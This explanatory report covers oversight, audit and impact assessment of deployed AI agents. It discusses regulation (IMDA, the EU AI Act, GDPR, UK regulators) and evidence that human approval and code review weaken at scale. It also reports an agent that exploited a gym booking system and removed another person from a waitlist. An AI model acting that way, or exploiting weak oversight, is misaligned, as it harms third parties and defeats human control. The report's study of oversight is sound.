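# Human Oversight, Auditing and Impact Assessment of AI Agents After Deployment

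## What do deployers of AI agents oversee, audit and assess?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to plan and take several steps towards a goal a person has set. While a chatbot can answer a question about a refund, an agent can look up the order, compare it with the returns policy, pay the money back and email the customer. An agent's deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority. Because the agent acts on real accounts and people in the deployer's name, the deployer has to supervise it for as long as it runs. This includes approving or refusing single actions, watching the running system, auditing its past conduct and assessing its effects on people.

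Large companies already use agents widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These are people's reports about their own employers, and they are weak evidence about business in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey, found that only 18% of firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% after weighting firms by employment.

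### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has a useful inventory of what goes into an agent. IMDA wrote it for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The first version was launched in Davos on 22 January 2026 and built on a general AI framework from 2020, according to the digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies, and updated the framework again on 5 June.

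The framework is voluntary. When Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked what would turn it from a "voluntary code" into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, MDDI (2026) named no trigger and said it would keep watching how sectors deploy agents and adjust the framework as necessary. In October 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told parliament that existing rules already apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them, as reported in The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*.

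Suppose an online retailer runs an agent that handles refund requests. Its central part is a model, in this case a large language model, that interprets the customer's message and plans a series of steps. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and the refund policy. Memory holds earlier exchanges with the same customer. Tools connect the model to the order database, the payment system and the email server. Without them, it could only produce text. Protocols standardise these connections and any connections to other agents.

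Deployers also examine controls and logs, which IMDA added to its list of core components in version 1.5. Controls include access permissions, automatic guardrails that block suspect actions, and requirements for human approval. Logs provide the trace, the step-by-step record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, messages and results. The addition makes sense because deployers often cannot retrain the model, but they can change what the agent is allowed to access and review what it did.

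The retailer's agent issues 2,000 refunds a day, and 1% of them are wrong. Each day, 100 of the refunds exceed €200 and average €400, while the other 1,900 average €40. To check a refund properly, a person opens the order, reads the customer's messages and compares both with the policy, which takes three minutes. These figures are illustrative and don't describe a real company.

### Action-space and autonomy

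Two agents with the same parts can differ greatly in their action-space and autonomy. An agent's tools and permissions determine its action-space, which is the set of actions it can take. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved.

If the retailer adds a tool for changing customers' delivery addresses, the agent's action-space grows, even if it still follows a fixed script. If the retailer instead replaces the script with an instruction to settle each complaint as the agent judges best, the agent's autonomy grows, although it gains no new powers. IMDA illustrates the same distinction between action-space and autonomy with two software engineering agents. One can search and read any file on its own initiative to diagnose a fault, but cannot write anything. The other can browse the web and modify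 files, but needs a person's approval at each step.

The distinction between the scope of an agent's actions and its autonomy helps a deployer choose a remedy. In its list of risk factors, IMDA places scope under the severity of harm and autonomy under the likelihood of harm. Roughly, removing a tool limits how bad a mistake can be, and tightening the procedure makes mistakes rarer. Access to external systems appears under both, because it lets an agent do damage outside the company and also exposes the agent to attack from there.

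### Who stands behind the agent

Few deployers build every part of an agent themselves. A model developer trains the underlying model. Platform and tooling providers supply the software the agent runs on and the services it connects to. A system provider assembles these into a working agent, the deployer puts it into use, and end users interact with it or rely on its output. "Provider" is the general term for an organisation that develops an AI system and places it on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name.

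One firm can hold several of these roles. If the retailer licenses a model but its own engineers write the instructions and connect the payment system, it is both system provider and deployer. If it buys a finished refund agent from a vendor, it is only the deployer, and it may be unable to see every tool call or learn how the vendor stores customers' data. IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for their agents' actions in either case. It advises them to settle obligations by contract and to ask vendors for disclosures and logs of tool calls. If a vendor can't supply these, the deployer should narrow the agent's job or look for another product.

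Deploying organisations also have to assign responsibility internally. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, divides it four ways for an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for whether the application is appropriate and properly overseen. A technology risk team advises on controls, an engineering group builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it.

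An agent's overseer is the person assigned to watch, approve, correct or stop it. At the retailer, this might be a customer service clerk. Often the overseer is the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents ask their own users for permission as they work, so the person who wants the task finished must also judge whether each step is safe.

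### Four levels of human involvement

How much an overseer does varies, and IMDA, drawing on work from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes four levels:

- "Agent proposes, human operates": a person reviews and approves every action.
- "Agent and human collaborate": the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before any payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
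- "Agent operates, human approves": the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
- "Agent operates, human observes": the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

An approval checkpoint is a point at which the agent must wait until a person approves, edits or refuses its next action. The levels differ mainly in how many checkpoints they have. It also makes more sense to assign levels to actions than to whole agents. For example, the retailer could let its agent pay small refunds without approval but require a clerk to approve any above €200.

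Two older terms for oversight are human "in the loop" and human "on the loop". Mitchell and colleagues define the first broadly, as people taking an active part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. For agents, it usually has the narrower meaning that the system stops and waits for a person. A human on the loop watches the system run and can step in, but the system does not wait.

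On that narrower reading, under "agent proposes, human operates", a person is in the loop for everything. Under "agent and human collaborate", a person is in the loop at the significant steps and on the loop in between. Under "agent operates, human approves", a person is in the loop for the large refunds, but there may be nobody in or on the loop for the small ones. "Agent operates, human observes" counts as on the loop only if someone is watching as the agent works and can stop it. An auditor who reads the traces a week later does not meet that condition, because the payments have already been made.

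### Approval, monitoring, audit and impact assessment

People use "oversight" loosely for all the activities in this table, but different people do them at different times to answer different questions.

| Activity | Who does it | When | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The overseer | Before an action takes effect | Should this action go ahead? |
| Monitoring | The team that runs the agent, helped by automatic alerts | While the agent runs | Is it behaving as expected, or must someone step in now? |
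| Audit | Someone other than those who run the agent | At set intervals, on past traces | Did the agent and its overseers meet the set criteria? |
| Impact assessment | The deployer, drawing on people who know those affected | Before launch, and again after a material change | Whom may it affect, how badly and how likely, and what will the deployer do about it? |

Suppose the refund agent rejects complaints written in clumsy English slightly more often than others. A clerk who approves single payments will never notice, because no single refusal looks odd. Monitoring may also miss the pattern if the total number of refunds stays normal. An auditor who compares a few thousand traces could find it if equal treatment is one of the audit criteria. Deployers use an impact assessment to identify the risk of unequal treatment so that it can be included in those criteria. A continuous audit repeats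 such documented checks against set criteria for as long as the agent is in use.

Impact assessment also has to cover people other than the customer. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, recently cited an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. That person was not the agent's user and had no say in any approval.

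Researchers differ on whether monitoring counts as oversight. Mitchell and colleagues include it, along with validating, intervening and overriding. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as supervision by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system or its effects. It treats monitoring system performance as a separate duty that the same person may also hold. This narrower definition is useful because under it a deployer can't count a dashboard as oversight when nobody who looks at it can change anything.

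### Why a check before launch is not enough

Deployers need to maintain ordinary software after release too, but they have further reasons to keep checking agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, because developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs far more than testing single answers, so most deployers cannot afford to test enough to get reliable results.

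The agent's surroundings also change, for example when a vendor updates the model or the retailer starts selling a kind of product that the refund policy doesn't cover. Some faults appear only when agents interact. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each agent could pass when tested alone. For these reasons, a large enough change to the agent, its permissions or its use, called a material change, requires a new assessment.

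Mitchell and colleagues conclude from the limits of testing that agents have to be assessed in real time, and that this calls for closer human supervision. Their case for real-time assessment is stronger than their case for closer supervision. Untested behaviour does need some check while the agent runs, but a fixed spending limit or an automatic alarm could sometimes provide it. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. Testing before launch is still worthwhile as a baseline, and in October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for it. The Straits Times reported that the kit also covers analysing logs and monitoring live behaviour.

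### When an overseer is effective

Putting a person in charge of an agent does not guarantee that they can oversee it effectively. Sterz and colleagues argue that the purpose of oversight is mainly to reduce risk, and propose four conditions for a person to achieve this. They hold that each condition is necessary and that the four together are sufficient.

The first is causal power, which means the overseer must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The retailer's clerk has it if pressing "refuse" stops the payment. If the bank has already sent the money when the button appears, and nobody can recover it, the clerk has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

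Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary, but a clerk who sees only the agent's one-line summary, and never the order or the customer's message, probably knows too little.

Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course of action and then follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. They consider this oversight ineffective even if the overseer is naturally diligent.

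Lastly, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other interests. Malice is the obvious failure, but conflicting roles can do similar damage. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must both guard against unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates. A refund clerk whose bonus depends on how many requests they clear per hour faces a similar conflict.

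According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, though they warn against reading this as a legal standard. On their account, a clerk who could not see the order is not morally responsible for a wrong refund, even if the approval log names the clerk.

Several familiar problems are failures of these conditions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that follows many repeated requests for approval. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over. It reduces epistemic access more slowly, so a clerk who could spot a bad refund at launch may no longer be able to two years later.

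A duty to justify decisions may make overseers more attentive, but it can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues note that someone who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass. Better jobs may improve overseers' motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds principles of work design to the four conditions, on the grounds that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, even though no interface can rule out bad ones.

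The conditions come from conceptual analysis and do not measure how many errors a deployer's overseers catch. One rough indicator is the override rate, the share of an agent's proposed actions that overseers reject or change. A low rate could mean that overseers approve everything without checking, or that the agent rarely errs. A more direct test is to insert a known error, also called a canary, into the work under review and see whether the overseer catches it. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how effective oversight must be for a given use.

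## What does the law require while an agent is running?

The European Union's AI Act details how people must oversee an AI system while it runs. These duties cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and they do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until then, deployers answer for their agents mainly under older law on data protection, consumer rights and financial services.

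### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. It covers them because its definition of an AI system includes any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The Omnibus uses the term "Agentic AI" in a new annex of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. The code shows which technologies a body is competent to assess but creates no duties for organisations that use agents.

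An agent's purpose determines its risk class under the AI Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current test in Article 6. An agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices, or if it is itself such a product. Software that serves only convenience, service efficiency or automation does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

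An agent is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III of the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

The retailer's refund agent is not high-risk on either ground. Issuing refunds is not a listed use, regardless of how much money the agent moves or how freely it decides. But if the retailer had the same agent screen job applicants, or decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the agent would fall under Annex III.

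Some systems on the list are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk of harm. This exception covers a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. It never covers a system that profiles people. An agent that files applications by date might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not. The provider decides whether the exception applies and documents its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see.

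A deployer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one, and Article 25 then treats the deployer as the provider. This can easily happen by accident, because a few lines of new instructions may be enough to change an agent's purpose. The retailer would then have all of a provider's obligations, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Omnibus requires the original provider to supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. The retailer should therefore look for such a term before it changes the agent's purpose.

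### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 applies first to providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

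- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Most of this list corresponds to epistemic access and causal power, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose for effective oversight. Article 14 does much less to secure the other two, self-control and fitting intentions. For example, it requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but a tired clerk may be aware of it and still approve whatever appears on the screen. It also has no rule against conflicting incentives.

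Article 14 requires people to approve an agent's actions in advance only when the system identifies people remotely by their biometric data. At least two competent people must each verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. For other high-risk systems, the choice between approval checkpoints and supervision of a running agent depends on risk, autonomy and context. An agent that acts without approval could comply, as long as someone can follow what it does and stop it.

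### What the deployer must keep doing

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Suppose the retailer buys a second agent, which is high-risk because it screens applicants for warehouse jobs. The retailer must follow the provider's instructions for using the agent. It must also make sure the agent's input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them.

The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources for this, so it does not fix how many overseers there must be or how many applications each may handle. But a recruiter who needs a manager's permission to override the agent probably doesn't have the necessary authority.

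The retailer must also monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions. Monitoring can lead to two different duties to act:

- If the retailer has reason to consider that the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay.
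- If the retailer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants could qualify even if nobody is physically injured. The duty to suspend starts earlier, as soon as there is "reason to consider" that there is a risk. If an auditor found that the agent was marking down applicants with foreign names, the retailer could not keep using the agent while waiting for proof. In practice, the retailer therefore needs people who can screen applications without the agent.

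The deployer must keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise. If the vendor hosts the agent, it may hold the logs instead. The provider has a matching duty to keep the logs it controls, but the deployer still needs a contract that gives it access. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events that help to identify risks and monitor operation, but it does not list tool calls or the agent's intermediate steps, so whether an auditor gets a full trace depends largely on the provider.

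Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

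A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and since the Omnibus also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two. The national authority will usually enforce this. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over many agents whose provider also built the underlying model, but that power covers a deployer only if it is the provider or belongs to the same corporate group.

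### The amended timetable

The Omnibus changed when Articles 14 and 26 apply, but not their wording. They now apply to Annex III systems, such as the recruitment agent, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems that are high-risk because of product safety law from 2 August 2028. The recitals cite late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

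The Commission may also limit Article 14 for product-related systems where product law already gives equal protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. This power does not extend to Article 26.

If a provider placed a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The recitals extend this relief to later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

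This relief suits a scanner better than an agent, because vendors can replace an agent's model or add tools at any time, and it is unclear from the amended text which of these changes are significant. A deployer that buys an agent in 2027 and expects frequent updates would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice, because capable autonomous agents appeared after legislators drafted it. They identify problems in five areas, of which oversight and performance matter most to deployers.

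They argue that the Act's oversight rules assume people can understand what an agent is doing and halt or reverse it. But an agent may act too fast for anyone to follow. It may also place orders or make payments that nobody can undo, in which case a stop button may have no clear "safe state" to return it to. They add that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when controlling agents depends on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging.

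The refund agent pays 2,000 refunds a day, or about one every 43 seconds if they are spread evenly over 24 hours. If a clerk takes ten minutes to notice a fault and press stop, the agent will have paid about 14 more refunds, worth roughly €800 at the illustrative average of €58. The stop button prevents further refunds but does not reverse those 14. An agent that made a payment every second would have made 600 in the same ten minutes.

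Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a correct answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and there may be no single correct allocation. They consider robustness a more useful measure but think the Act treats it too narrowly by focusing on technical backups. An agent's goals may drift gradually, or the agent may fail only after long use. How well the accuracy objection holds depends on the agent's job as well as the technology. The retailer can say that 1% of refunds are wrong because its policy defines a correct refund. If the retailer told the agent to use its own judgment on each complaint, that error rate would lose much of its meaning.

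Their other complaints are that:

- the Act's list of attacks leaves out prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads;
- its privacy rules assume that a provider gathers data before launch, although agents keep collecting it;
- its main tool for fair decisions, the fundamental rights assessment, leaves out many private employers.

A defender of the Act could reply that its duties are deliberately general so they can cover technology the legislators had not seen, and the text gives this some support. Article 8 ties compliance to a system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 14 ties oversight to its level of autonomy. The cybersecurity rule requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its outputs, which seems broad enough to cover prompt injection, though the rule's list of examples omits it. Article 12 also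 requires automatic logging, so the Act doesn't rely on human attention alone.

The reply is weaker on irreversible actions, because a general duty to make oversight proportionate leaves open whether the provider should delay payments, cap them or require approval.

Gardhouse and Oueslati ask for harmonised standards that explain how to oversee autonomous agents, rather than a rewrite of Article 14. Providers that follow these technical specifications can presume that their systems comply with the law. When Gardhouse and Oueslati wrote in May 2026, the standards for high-risk systems were unfinished and delayed to late 2026. After the Omnibus took effect, White & Case noted that many of the standards and guidelines were still in development.

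Standards of this kind mainly help providers. Deployers may benefit more from a small change the European Union made to Article 96, which requires the Commission to also issue guidelines on Article 26. The recitals call for the Commission to have its support measures ready "in due time", and the value of the extra sixteen months for Annex III systems depends a good deal on whether it does.

### What applies already

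A few parts of the AI Act now cover all agents, including the refund agent. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, concerns AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly. Deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough of this knowledge. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they do not have to guarantee any particular level. Most of the transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. One requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

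The new Article 4a allows deployers, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, though it does not oblige anyone to look for bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary, no other data would suffice and strict safeguards are in place. Auditors may want to use this permission.

The older and broader rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view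 and contest the decision.

The effect of a decision has to be significant, so Article 22 will rarely cover the refusal of a €40 refund. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement as examples of decisions that qualify. Article 22 would therefore apply to both of the retailer's possible new uses for its agents even before December 2027.

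Article 22 also requires the decision to be solely automated. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. This suggests that a deployer cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve" when the machine's output effectively settles the matter. If clerks at the retailer approve every rejection the recruitment agent proposes, the override rate of zero could become evidence against the company.

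The Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case reported that the amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR and made the quality of human involvement an explicit legal test. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations have more freedom to make significant decisions this way, except where they use sensitive data, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

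### The UK regulators' position

The UK has no general AI statute, and its regulators apply the laws they already enforce to agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the competition authority (CMA), the financial regulator (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) reports that all four agree agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes". In their view, an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation that uses it.

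According to the paper, ICO rules require traceable logs and meaningful human involvement, and organisations should define clear thresholds at which an agent must ask for approval. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the retailer's case, a customer may find it hard to contest an agent's opaque decision to deny a refund, and that opacity could put the deployer in breach of consumer, contract and data protection law.

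The DRCF presents the paper as material for debate and warns readers not to treat it as current or future policy. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* argues that it carries some weight anyway, and tells clients that human involvement in serious decisions must be more than rubber-stamping. Later events support this view, as the regulators repeated the main point in firmer terms in November. Poultney (2026) reported on 2 November that the four regulators hold organisations that deploy agents responsible for how the agents are used and for complying with existing law. A joint letter to ministers followed on 16 November. According to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), the letter demanded that firms identify and meet their legal requirements before launch and check later product changes against them.

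William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, wrote on 24 November that organisations that develop, deploy or integrate agents for consumers must be able to show how they comply with data protection law "on an ongoing basis" (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities*). He conceded that such agents raise some novel legal questions. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. For consumer law, Mondaq's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* points to CMA guidance called *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm's note for retailers, also concludes from the regulators' joint statement that businesses remain responsible for what their agents do.

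GlobalCapital's August editorial *The UK needs better AI governance* argues that a company whose plans fall into a grey area has to ask a regulator case by case or wait for a temporary exemption. The complaint has some merit. The regulators have settled who is responsible, but neither the DRCF's advice on thresholds nor the AI Act sets a number for how many actions one clerk may approve in an hour, or for the amount above which an agent must stop and ask.

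### Financial firms

Financial supervisors have been more explicit than most about who is responsible. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether they built the agent or bought it. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. Its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers, also applies to agents.

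Incident reporting requirements are also widening. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's existing rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. As written, this goes beyond the AI Act, which requires deployers to report serious incidents and risks but does not separately require them to report near-misses. The article also cites a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October, in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The sample does not represent the whole sector, but it suggests that the supervisors are addressing firms that already use agents.

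FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, applies the same principle. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), it reminded member firms that its rules are technology-neutral, so their ordinary duty to supervise the business also covers generative AI tools.

### Duties and dates

| Duty | Who bears it | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for effective human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Provider of a high-risk system | Binding | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for product-related systems |
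| Competent overseers, monitoring, suspension, incident notices, logs, notice to workers (AI Act, Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Binding | Same dates |
| Support for staff's AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Binding, with no set level | February 2025; softened in July 2026 |
| Limits and safeguards for solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Organisation responsible for the decision | Binding in the EU | May 2018 |
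| Safeguards for decisions without meaningful human involvement | Organisation responsible for the decision | Binding in the UK | Already applies |
| Consumer law and the FCA's rules, including the Consumer Duty | The business; for the FCA's rules, the regulated firm and its senior managers | Binding in the UK | Already applies |
| Approval thresholds for agents (DRCF paper) | Deployer | Advice, not policy | Published March 2026 |

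## Can people check an agent action by action?

An approval checkpoint protects people only if the reviewer reads the request and can recognise a bad one. Most of the evidence on whether reviewers do this comes from programming, because software engineers were the first to use agents at scale. People overseeing coding agents approve nearly everything, and in one large experiment they approved most of the dangerous actions too.

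### What users do with approval requests

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It edits software and runs commands on the user's computer, and by default it originally asked for approval before each command or file change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives the figure as 97%.

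A high approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't show whether a clerk is checking carefully. If 1% of the retailer's refunds are wrong, a perfect clerk would approve 99% of them, and a clerk who approved everything without looking would approve 100%.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Part of the gap may come from developers rejecting safe plans that they dislike for other reasons. But it is also consistent with people thinking harder about one request that covers a meaningful amount of work than about the fortieth small one.

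Many users stop the requests altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how this changes as users gain experience. It uses data from Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not inspect the records by hand, so they had Claude classify them, for example by how complex the task was and whether a person was involved.

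Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

These figures compare people at different levels of experience. The auto-approval data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start. Anthropic also notes that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

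By the summer of 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and the rule was often broad enough to allow almost any command.

The agent can also stop on its own to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic found that 35% of these stops offered the user a choice between approaches and 11% sought approval or confirmation before an action. This is useful to a deployer, but it depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. A refund agent that has confidently misread the returns policy is unlikely to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

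Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get more complex. In the sample of customers' agents, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

All of this evidence comes from a vendor's account of its own product, and the vendor profits when customers let the product run longer. The evidence on experience and interruptions is also almost entirely about coding.

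### When agents produce more than people can review

Developers can check an agent's work in larger pieces, after it has written the code but before the code goes live. They do this through pull requests, bundles of proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before merging them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

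The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company gave the researchers its records but took no part in the analysis. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, based on the company's own labels.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
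| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer can read a pull request carefully and still approve it without comment, but the median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines, which should have given reviewers more to comment on.

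The usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

The flat merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that review still worked. The merge rate would stay high even if reviewers approved everything without careful review, and a revert happens only after someone notices a fault. Neither measure captures slow damage, such as code that nobody can maintain two years later, and growth in the total number of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts. The company may also have attached its AI label to safer changes. The rates would also stay flat if the AI reviewers caught what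 people used to catch, or if human review had never prevented many reverts, and the data can't separate these explanations.

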